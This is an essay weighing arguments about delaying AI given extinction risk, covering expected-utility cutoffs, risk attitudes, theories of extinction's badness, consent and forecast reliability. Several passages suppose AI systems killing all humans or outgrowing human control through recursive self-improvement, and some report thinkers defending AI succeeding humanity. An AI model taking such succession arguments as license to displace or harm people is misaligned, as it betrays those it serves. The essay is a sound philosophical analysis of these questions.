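All of this assumes that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He worries less about a leading company using its head start to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends when competitors catch up. But he thinks the leaders are at most a few months ahead, which would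 leave little time for those precautions. He concludes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Houlden's calculations also show that enthusiasm for AI can be a reason to pause. He considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. In his examples, the pause is worthwhile only if utility has low curvature and either people give a lot of weight to the future or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. People whose utility has low curvature want to run AI for longer, so they probably gain more from making each year safer.

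### Do future generations count?

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom's person-affecting view leaves out these lives, which an impersonal view would count. People who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about whether to delay AI.

Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe today and that a ten-year delay would remove the risk completely. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching now gives the average person alive today an expected 1,120 more years of life. Waiting gives about 1,100, because more than a fifth of the people alive today would die during the delay. If Omar counts only people alive today and wants to maximise their expected years of life, he should oppose the delay.

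Ruth counts future generations and thinks humanity could last for another million years. Ten years of delay would be one hundred-thousandth of that future, so even if those years were worth nothing, she should accept the delay if it cut the risk by as little as 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best on an impersonal view if they made extinction less likely. But Ruth's figure depends on her forecast. If humanity could expect only another 500 years, as in Thorstad's example of a constant 20% risk per century, the delay would have to cut the risk by up to about 2 percentage points.

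Giving future generations less weight than this can still justify a longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, people alive today should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%. By then, about 42% of them would have died, compared with 20% after nine years.

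However, concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. Jones gave later years much more weight in his model with infinite consumption. With a curvature of 2 and no change in lifespans, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. But if AI doubles lifespans, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. That increase assumes that people must take the risk now or never get the longer lives. If they could develop the same medicine safely a century later, nearly all of those generations would still get it, so there would be little reason to take such a risk.

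Häggström objects that Bostrom has left out much of what people alive today want. Many of them care about what happens after their deaths, so a calculation of their own years and comfort doesn't capture their preferences. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would dismiss even 1% as absurd. (He also thinks that nobody should take the gamble without the consent of most of the world's population.)

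Another objection is that counting expected years treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet that plan would leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about humanity's future should think it less bad than a 97% chance of extinction. Jones also treats the two as equivalent, but accepts that treating extinction as worse could lead to lower risk cutoffs.

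Bostrom has told critics that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the risk below which superintelligence would raise life expectancy in his simplest model, which ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years. He also sees a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He says he deliberately left out future generations because he wanted to work out what the person-affecting view implies. He doesn't think that view is the whole truth, but it may be part of a more complicated one.

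That answers the charge that Bostrom recommends a 97% gamble. But Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for which half of the analysis he chose to publish first, because AI companies and governments could act on it before he writes the other half.

### Can people value the outcomes equally and still disagree?

Jones and Bostrom both average the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is expected utility, and most economists use it as their standard of rational choice. By this standard, an 80% chance of an outcome worth 100, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as a certain outcome worth 80. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person can value the two differently.

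*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) describes a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a risky start-up. The start-up job has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, if the start-up fails, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so by the standard theory it is very slightly better than the stable job.

Buchak calculates the same total differently. The start-up guarantees at least 1, with an 80% chance of adding another 3, a 30% chance of adding 2 more, and a 1% chance of adding a final 1, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, each person also has a risk function *r*(*p*), which is the weight they give to a benefit they have only a probability *p* of getting. Someone who squares the probabilities gives the 80% chance a weight of 0.64 and the 30% chance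 a weight of 0.09. For them, the start-up is worth about 3.1 and the stable job is clearly better. Someone who takes square roots would value the start-up at about 4.9.

For a gamble with only two outcomes, the formula is

value of the worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (value of the better outcome − value of the worse outcome),

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. Suppose Ruth and Omar now agree that successful AI would be worth 100, extinction 0 and life without AI 70, and that AI has an 80% chance of success. Omar uses expected utility, so the gamble is worth 80 to him and he should go ahead. Ruth squares the probability of success, so it is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64 to her and she should refuse. They agree on every probability and on the value of every outcome, but they disagree about how to combine them.

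Ruth's attitude to risk therefore gives her a lower cutoff. Omar should accept any risk below 30%, but Ruth should accept only risks below about 16%. They both estimate the risk at 20%, so Omar should accept it and Ruth should not. The same attitude would lower Bostrom's cutoff from 97% to about 83%, and the one in Jones's table from 35% to about 19%.

A person may be cautious because of the curvature of their utility, their risk function, or both. Curvature describes how much an outcome is worth to them, and they can think that each extra dollar adds less to their well-being even when no risk is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the risk function describes how much someone cares about what happens if things go badly compared with what happens if they go well.

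Buchak's main evidence that people need a risk function is a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many take the chance of $5 million. No set of utilities for the three amounts can make both choices maximise expected utility, because the first would require an 11% chance of $1 million to be worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million, and the second would require the opposite.

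Squaring the probabilities can explain both choices. If $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 1.5, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.985. In the other choice, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.015.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's is that they can make people's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose the person in Allais's example has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million straight away. Otherwise, they will choose between $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, they prefer to plan on taking the million, which guarantees them $1 million whatever happens. But if they reach the choice, they value the gamble at about 1.24 and the million still at 1, so they would abandon their plan.

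Buchak argues that the usual arguments all fail to show that rationality requires maximising expected utility. If she is right, Omar can't call Ruth irrational just for choosing a certain 70 over a gamble with an expected value of 80. If Buchak is wrong, Ruth needs another reason to refuse the gamble, such as placing a higher value on life without AI or believing that waiting would make AI safer.

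## Does everyone judge human extinction by AI to be the worst outcome?

Jones and Bostrom both give extinction a value of 0, and people who disagree with that figure will have different risk cutoffs. Omar's cutoff was 30% because he valued extinction at 0, life without AI at 70 and life with successful AI at 100. Someone who shares the last two values but thinks that AI systems would carry on much of what matters after killing us might value extinction by AI at 40, which raises their cutoff to 50%. Someone else might value it at −200 because of how horribly people would die, and their cutoff would be 10%. If the risk is 20%, the person who chose 40 should go ahead and the person who chose −200 should refuse. Anyone who values extinction by AI at more than 70 should go ahead however high the risk is.

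### Dying out and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as people separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if people suffered or died early against their will. Torres sorts theories of extinction into three groups by how they evaluate the state that follows.

On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, and the end of humanity itself adds nothing to how bad it is. If a superintelligent AI killed all eight billion of us with drones and engineered viruses, this would be the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill more people. But if the AI used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last people died of old age about 120 years later, nothing bad would necessarily have happened. Equivalence theorists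 disagree about a sudden, painless death for everyone. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus think that death can't harm the person who dies, while others think it harms people by depriving them of the years they would have lived.

Further-loss views also count what would be missing afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the first disaster, because the surviving 1% could rebuild. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years. Other further-loss theorists point to the loss of art, science, or the only beings we know of that can act for moral reasons. Further-loss theorists can object to extinction even if everyone chooses it. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called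 a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy.

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species. Almost all of them reject killing as a means of extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, only asks people not to have children.

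Most people in all three groups would agree that things were getting worse as the death toll of an AI attack rose towards eight billion. They would disagree about the effect of the last death. An equivalence theorist would think things had stopped getting worse, a further-loss theorist would think they had suddenly become much worse, and a pro-extinctionist would think they had started to improve.

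### Could AI systems carry on what matters?

Further-loss theorists also disagree about whether extinction by AI would destroy the future's value. Matthew Barnett, the accelerationist who debated Ryan Greenblatt about pauses, has criticised the argument that the future is so valuable that even a small cut in the risk justifies a long delay. He thinks the argument works for an asteroid that would leave nobody to build a civilisation. But AI systems that killed us could build one too, perhaps across many galaxies. If their lives mattered as much as ours, most of the future's value would survive.

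Barnett concludes that people who treat AI as they would the asteroid value the human species for its own sake, which he calls speciesism. He compares replacement by AI to one human generation dying and the next taking over. This comparison fits a gradual handover better than a massacre, because a new generation doesn't usually kill the one before it.

Barnett thinks the death of everyone alive would be a moral disaster. But he weighs it mainly against AI's benefits to the same people, so he thinks delay makes sense for someone who puts the risk of extinction above about 50%, and acceleration for someone who puts it below about 15%. Ruth and Omar's estimate of 20% falls between these thresholds.

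Some writers define "human" so broadly that AI systems could qualify. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count descendants with at least our moral status, even if they aren't biological. By these definitions, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. So two people who want to prevent "human extinction" may want to prevent different things.

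Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, defended succession by AI in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that it is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
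4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion also covers succession by humans who have used AI to enhance themselves. Even if all four of his points are true, it follows only that succession will happen at some time, so someone could accept them and still want to delay it by a century. Nor does it follow that succession would be good. Sutton argues for that separately, on the grounds that the universe is moving from life that copies itself without understanding how it works to intelligence that people, and later machines, design. He thinks we should be proud of starting this, and that we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring.

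Patel replied that seeing them as family wouldn't settle the matter, because we would worry about handing power to the next generation of humans if we knew they would be Nazis. Sutton agreed that any change should be voluntary, and an AI that killed everyone would violate that condition. But AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking the idea of succession, reports that when someone asked Sutton about human extinction, he said it would be OK if we really were holding the universe back.

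### Objections to replacement

AI successors might feel nothing, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness, and many further-loss theorists would think it no better than an empty one. Barnett disagrees because he cares about whether beings get what they want, and doesn't think they need to be conscious in any deeper sense to matter. In the comments under Grace's post, he wrote that AI systems with complex minds and long-term plans would very likely have moral value, even if their goals seemed meaningless to us. Greenblatt replied that on this view, a world run by an AI that wants only paperclips could have substantial value, but some AI-run worlds could still be many orders of magnitude better than others. So even people who welcome AI successors have a reason to care which ones we build.

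A reader of Barnett's essay objected that he had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours. Barnett replied that it could just as easily be more valuable, so we should suspend judgment. But even if the uncertainty is symmetrical, people needn't be indifferent. Suppose a human civilisation is worth 100 and an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, so both have an expected value of 100. Someone who squares probabilities, as Buchak's theory allows, would value the AI civilisation at only 50 and prefer the human one. Killing eight billion people would also count against replacement.

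Daniel Faggella, who organised a 2025 symposium on AI successors, compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asks why we should insist on carrying it if AI could take it further. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) answers that things are valuable to someone, not from the viewpoint of the cosmos, and that we are valuable to ourselves. AI Frontiers similarly defends caring more about those we are closely connected to, as parents do about their children. Barnett thinks such arguments privilege an arbitrary group, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how they sound.

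His reply doesn't work against people's claim not to be killed. People can object to an AI killing them without believing that humans matter more than machines, just as a homeowner can object to a burglar without believing that she is the better person. Häggström goes further in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* and holds that people have a right not to have their lives suddenly uprooted without their consent, even by AI that companies know how to control. But these claims protect only individual people. If everyone freely chose to have no children and leave the world to AI, nobody could complain of being forced out, and anyone who still objected would have to value humanity's continuation itself.

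### Why might an empty world be better?

The South African philosopher David Benatar argued in 2006 that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

| | If a person exists | If that person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody misses out |

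Benatar argues that someone who never exists avoids every pain, which is good, and loses nothing by having no pleasures. He concludes that never existing is better than even a wonderful life that contains one pinprick. As support, most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony, but few think that couples have a duty to create happy children, and nobody grieves that Mars has no happy inhabitants.

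An obvious objection is that people may have a strong duty not to cause harm but only a weak duty to create benefits, which would explain the judgments about children without the asymmetry. It is also odd to say that the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure can't be bad unless somebody exists to regret it.

Even if the asymmetry is correct, it doesn't justify killing anyone. Missing pleasures are bad when someone misses out on them, and a person who dies early does. Benatar also distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing, so he can think it would have been better if someone had never been born and still think that killing them would harm them. He opposes what he calls "killing-extinction" and accepts only "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children. He also considers allowing some births to make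 life less miserable for the last generations.

However, the asymmetry doesn't forbid killing either. Someone who accepted it and thought we should always minimise total harm could argue that preventing the pain of trillions of future people justifies killing eight billion. To reject this argument, a follower of Benatar needs another moral claim, such as that nobody may kill people to prevent future births.

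The asymmetry should also apply to AI systems if they can feel pain. A follower of Benatar should therefore think that replacing humanity with conscious AI systems would be worse than leaving the world empty, because it would create new beings who suffer.

### How would four people judge the same 20%?

Suppose Ruth, Omar, Mei and Karl agree there is a 20% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people and then build its own civilisation. Omar holds an equivalence view. Ruth and Mei both hold further-loss views, but Ruth cares about humanity's future in particular, while Mei thinks an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours. Karl accepts both Benatar's asymmetry and his objection to killing, so he doesn't count the prevention of human births in favour of killing everyone.

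A 20% chance of eight billion deaths is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Governments could halve the risk at almost no cost through safeguards such as testing AI systems more carefully before companies release them. This would prevent 800 million expected deaths, and all four support it.

Governments could instead halve the risk by delaying AI for ten years, but a billion people would then die of diseases that AI would have cured. Suppose all four think a death from disease is as bad as a death caused by AI. The delay would then lead to 200 million more deaths than it prevents. Omar, Mei and Karl oppose it, but Ruth supports it because it also makes humanity ten percentage points more likely to have a future.

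| | What is bad about the replacement | Safeguards at almost no cost | Delay that costs a billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar (equivalence) | The deaths | Support | Oppose |
| Ruth (further loss, human future) | The deaths and the loss of humanity's future | Support | Support |
| Mei (further loss, AI future counts) | The deaths | Support | Oppose |
| Karl (pro-extinctionist) | The deaths and any suffering by AI systems | Support | Oppose |

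If the delay led to only 500 million deaths, it would save more people than it killed, and all four would support it. Their theories about the state after extinction affect their decision only when preventing the deaths from extinction isn't enough reason to support the delay.

New facts about AI could also change who agrees with whom. If Mei learned that AI systems can't be conscious, she might decide that their civilisation would be worthless and join Ruth in supporting the costlier delay. If Karl learned that they can be conscious and will often suffer, he would have a reason to oppose building them, even if they never harmed a human.

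### How common are these views?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 579 people in two American samples and one Chinese sample whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In each sample, 66–70% thought it would be bad, 21–27% neither good nor bad, and about 7–9% good. The question didn't mention AI, and those who answered "good" may never have heard of anything like Benatar's argument.

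Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public, replacing his disaster that kills 99% of people with one that kills 80%. Most participants ranked no disaster as best and extinction as worst. Of these, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the step from 80% dead to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. When the researchers told other participants that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long and much happier future, the figures rose to 77% and 67%.

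The majority in the first version don't necessarily hold equivalence views. The first step kills 80% of humanity and the second kills 20%, so someone could think that losing the future is as bad as killing another half of humanity and still judge the first step to be worse. Coleman and colleagues also found that people tended to think extinction was bad whether or not it involved suffering, and that the loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly.

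Neither survey asked about AI successors. Koçak and colleagues found four podcast speakers who argued that machines could carry life's legacy beyond Earth even if humans died out, which shows only that the idea has defenders. According to AI Frontiers, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, informally estimates that about 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. The Vox reporter met employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium, but people who attend such an event are hardly typical of their companies.

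People who think extinction would be bad also may not want governments to put preventing it first. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, so at an agreed 20%, at least half of the participants in each country would still put something else first. These thresholds are easy to move. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, the median was 20% in one group and 9.5% in another that had first considered a threat to a city of a million people. But the second group gave preventing extinction no more priority over problems such as healthcare and homelessness than the first group did.

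## Who may impose the risk, and how certain must the estimate be?

Suppose Ruth and Omar agree on every part of Omar's calculation, which favours building AI. They both put the risk at 20%, agree on how good or bad each outcome would be, and maximise expected utility. Ruth can still object that the companies are risking her life without asking her. She can also doubt that a government should rely on the 20% estimate, even though it is her own best guess.

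### Does a gamble with everyone's life need consent?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge while you and your two closest relatives are in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman had more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe, the stakes were far larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, hadn't asked the people he was putting at risk.

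The larger stakes support him less clearly than the other two, because the possible benefits are also larger. Few drivers would jump a bridge to save five minutes, but some would do it to get a dying child to hospital. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, but that doesn't show that it was right to take the risk.

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth could refuse AI, one person could stop it, and the same rule would let one person stop almost any large project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks anything weaker than an individual veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people couldn't opt out. Häggström therefore gives up the veto and asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. But if 60% of the world's population agreed, the other 3.2 billion people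 would still face a risk they had refused.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people impose risks of death on each other all the time, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu. This shows that a rule against imposing any risk without consent is too strict. But the risk from one car journey is tiny, most people who bear such risks also benefit from imposing them, and elected governments set the rules of the road. A 20% risk of extinction that a few companies impose on everyone else has none of these features.

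Häggström believes that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites press reports of polls from 2023 and 2025 on whether Americans want AI smarter than humans and whether Britons want stricter rules. These polls don't measure how much risk the public would accept, because someone could want stricter rules whether the risk was 1% or 50%. The thresholds that Coleman and colleagues found don't measure this either. They concern society's highest priority, and a person could put healthcare first and still refuse to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe.

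The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the highest risk of extinction he would accept from continued AI development, which he calls his "Faust parameter", at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one product at a time. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Voters would therefore need to consent to the whole programme of releases.

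### Could anyone reasonably reject the risk?

A majority can vote for something that is unfair to the minority. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives each person more protection than majority voting does. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. To test a principle, contractualists compare the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint any one person has against the alternatives. They don't add complaints together, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death.

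Risk makes this harder, because people's complaints depend on whether we look at their chances beforehand or at what happens to them. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Each of those children has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have. But beforehand, every child has good reason to prefer the second vaccine. Frick defends judging by people's chances beforehand, which favours that vaccine.

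This approach can favour Omar. Suppose the choice is between launching AI now at a 20% risk and waiting ten years until it is safe, and that everyone who survives the launch gets Bostrom's 1,400 years. If each person's death rate is constant, as he assumes, a young man who expects to live another 60 years has an 85% chance of surviving the wait, compared with an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. An older woman who expects to live another eight years has only a 29% chance of surviving the wait. Launching now lowers his chance of survival by five percentage points, while waiting lowers hers by 51, so she has the stronger complaint.

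Looking at final outcomes doesn't clearly help Ruth either. In Frick's example, some children will almost certainly die, but nobody knows which ones. Delay also has near-certain, unidentified victims, whereas an immediate launch has an 80% chance of killing nobody.

But the calculation assumes that everyone shares the benefits. A farmer whose country will never afford the new medicines would bear the 20% risk and gain nothing. If complaints are measured only by how many years each person stands to lose, hers could still be smaller than the older woman's. To reject the launch, she has to argue that being killed by someone else's project is grounds for a stronger complaint than not being saved by it.

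### Is delay a way of killing people?

Omar can reply that delay also has victims who never consented. Like Bostrom, he can compare launching superintelligence to a risky operation. But a surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and the launch would be like operating on the whole ward, including patients who had refused. Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

Many people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. In the previous section's example, a ten-year delay prevented 800 million expected deaths from AI but led to a billion deaths from disease. Omar, Mei and Karl opposed the delay because they counted all deaths equally. They would support it if they counted a death caused by AI as more than 1.25 times as bad as a death that AI could have prevented. So people who agree about every probability, and about how bad dying is for the person who dies,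 can still disagree about the delay because only some of them give killing extra weight.

The distinction between causing and allowing deaths applies most clearly to a company, which would cause the deaths, even if unintentionally. A government that lets the company proceed would only allow them. A government that imposes a halt would stop other people from offering a cure. This is like holding back a rescuer, which many people think is much worse than failing to attempt a rescue.

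Still, police may stop an ambulance from taking a short cut through a crowded market, even if the patient might die on the longer route. They should stop it if the short cut has a one in five chance of killing a pedestrian, but they should probably let it through if the chance is one in a million. The patient has a claim to help, but not to help that puts other people in serious danger. Ruth can use this argument to defend a halt if the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The argument supports her much less if the chance is 0.01%, because the people who would die waiting for medicine then have a far stronger case.

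### Can a government rely on a guess?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that companies and individuals may find estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe helpful. But they argue that governments have to justify restrictions to the people they restrict, and that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and think all of them fail for extinction by AI.

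The inductive way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

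The deductive way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Some forecasters have tried to model AI by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control the resulting AI.

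That leaves subjective judgment, the kind of probability that Ruth and Omar share. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with training or a strong record in forecasting, was 0.38%.

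A good record on other questions doesn't show that someone's estimates of AI risk are reliable, since a person who predicts elections well may know nothing about superintelligence. People who exaggerate rare dangers are also very hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Their formula implies that larger errors are easier to detect, and that someone who never went below 20% would be detected after several hundred forecasts. But scoring forecasts on other questions still wouldn't detect someone who is accurate about everything except AI.

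Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because they think the people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case.

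Politicians and journalists can make a weak estimate even less useful. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is about a thousand times higher than the figure Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that people assume the builders of AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* puts Hinton's own estimate at 10–20%, although the list Growiec and Prettner used had it at 50%.

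### Is ignorance a reason to relax?

Scott Alexander had already criticized a more careless argument from uncertainty in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of radical new technology and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander thinks this amounts to saying that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine.

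Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The lack of any record of such visits would hardly be a reason not to worry. Listing 99 harmless reasons for the visit wouldn't show that the danger was small either, because the reasons needn't be equally likely. Past cases don't settle the matter. About a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

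Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this form of Cowen's mistake, since they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and want governments to prepare for a range of possible risks. But they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that uncertainty applies to this claim too, so they can't be confident about it either. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* similarly thought that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

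Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that a probability doesn't measure how much someone knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a coin you know is fair, and also for one you suspect is biased in an unknown direction. He grants that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about the weather, but thinks "20%" still conveys more than "fairly unlikely".

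Ruth and Omar could accept all of this, agree that 20% is their best guess and that the evidence behind it is poor, and still disagree about who has to prove what. Häggström wants AI companies to show that the risk is small before they release a model, so poor evidence is a reason not to release it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify restrictions, so poor evidence is a reason not to restrict it.

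### Policies that don't need a number

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They rejected nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few organisations by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. They expected it to be hard to enforce and to concentrate power.

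Some of their recommendations are unsafe under some forecasts. They also favoured competition and freely available models, but admitted that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They wanted governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't yet happened, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. It estimates that freely available models were only months behind the best ones, so restrictions could give governments little extra time to prepare. It recommends that governments use that time to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power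 grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

These measures work best against attacks that leave survivors to repair the damage. Extinction leaves none, so resilience can help against it only by stopping a crisis from getting that far. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor think possible. If so, institutions that adapt over decades might be too slow.

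Narayanan has since taken this possibility into account, saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that their framework holds unless there is a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement. In September, Narayanan wrote that fully automated recursive self-improvement could upset the balance between human and AI control, and that it was a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. A government could regulate it without agreement on p(doom), but would still need some reason to think it dangerous.

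### Why precaution may give no answer

The precautionary principle is another way to act without a reliable probability. In its mild form, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this is close to Alexander's point about ignorance. A stronger form forbids an activity until someone shows it is safe, which is roughly what Häggström asks of AI companies.

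The maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is more exact. If the worst outcome of building AI is extinction, and the worst outcome of a halt is that people go on dying of diseases that AI would have cured, the rule favours a halt. It would do so even if the risk of extinction were one in a trillion, because the rule takes no account of probability. Someone who followed it everywhere could hardly cross a street, since even that, Häggström notes, has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

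The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), thinks the rule is usually a terrible guide for regulators, but he describes four conditions in which it can be attractive:

1. The worst outcome is very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst outcome is very improbable, but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost.
3. Extremely bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

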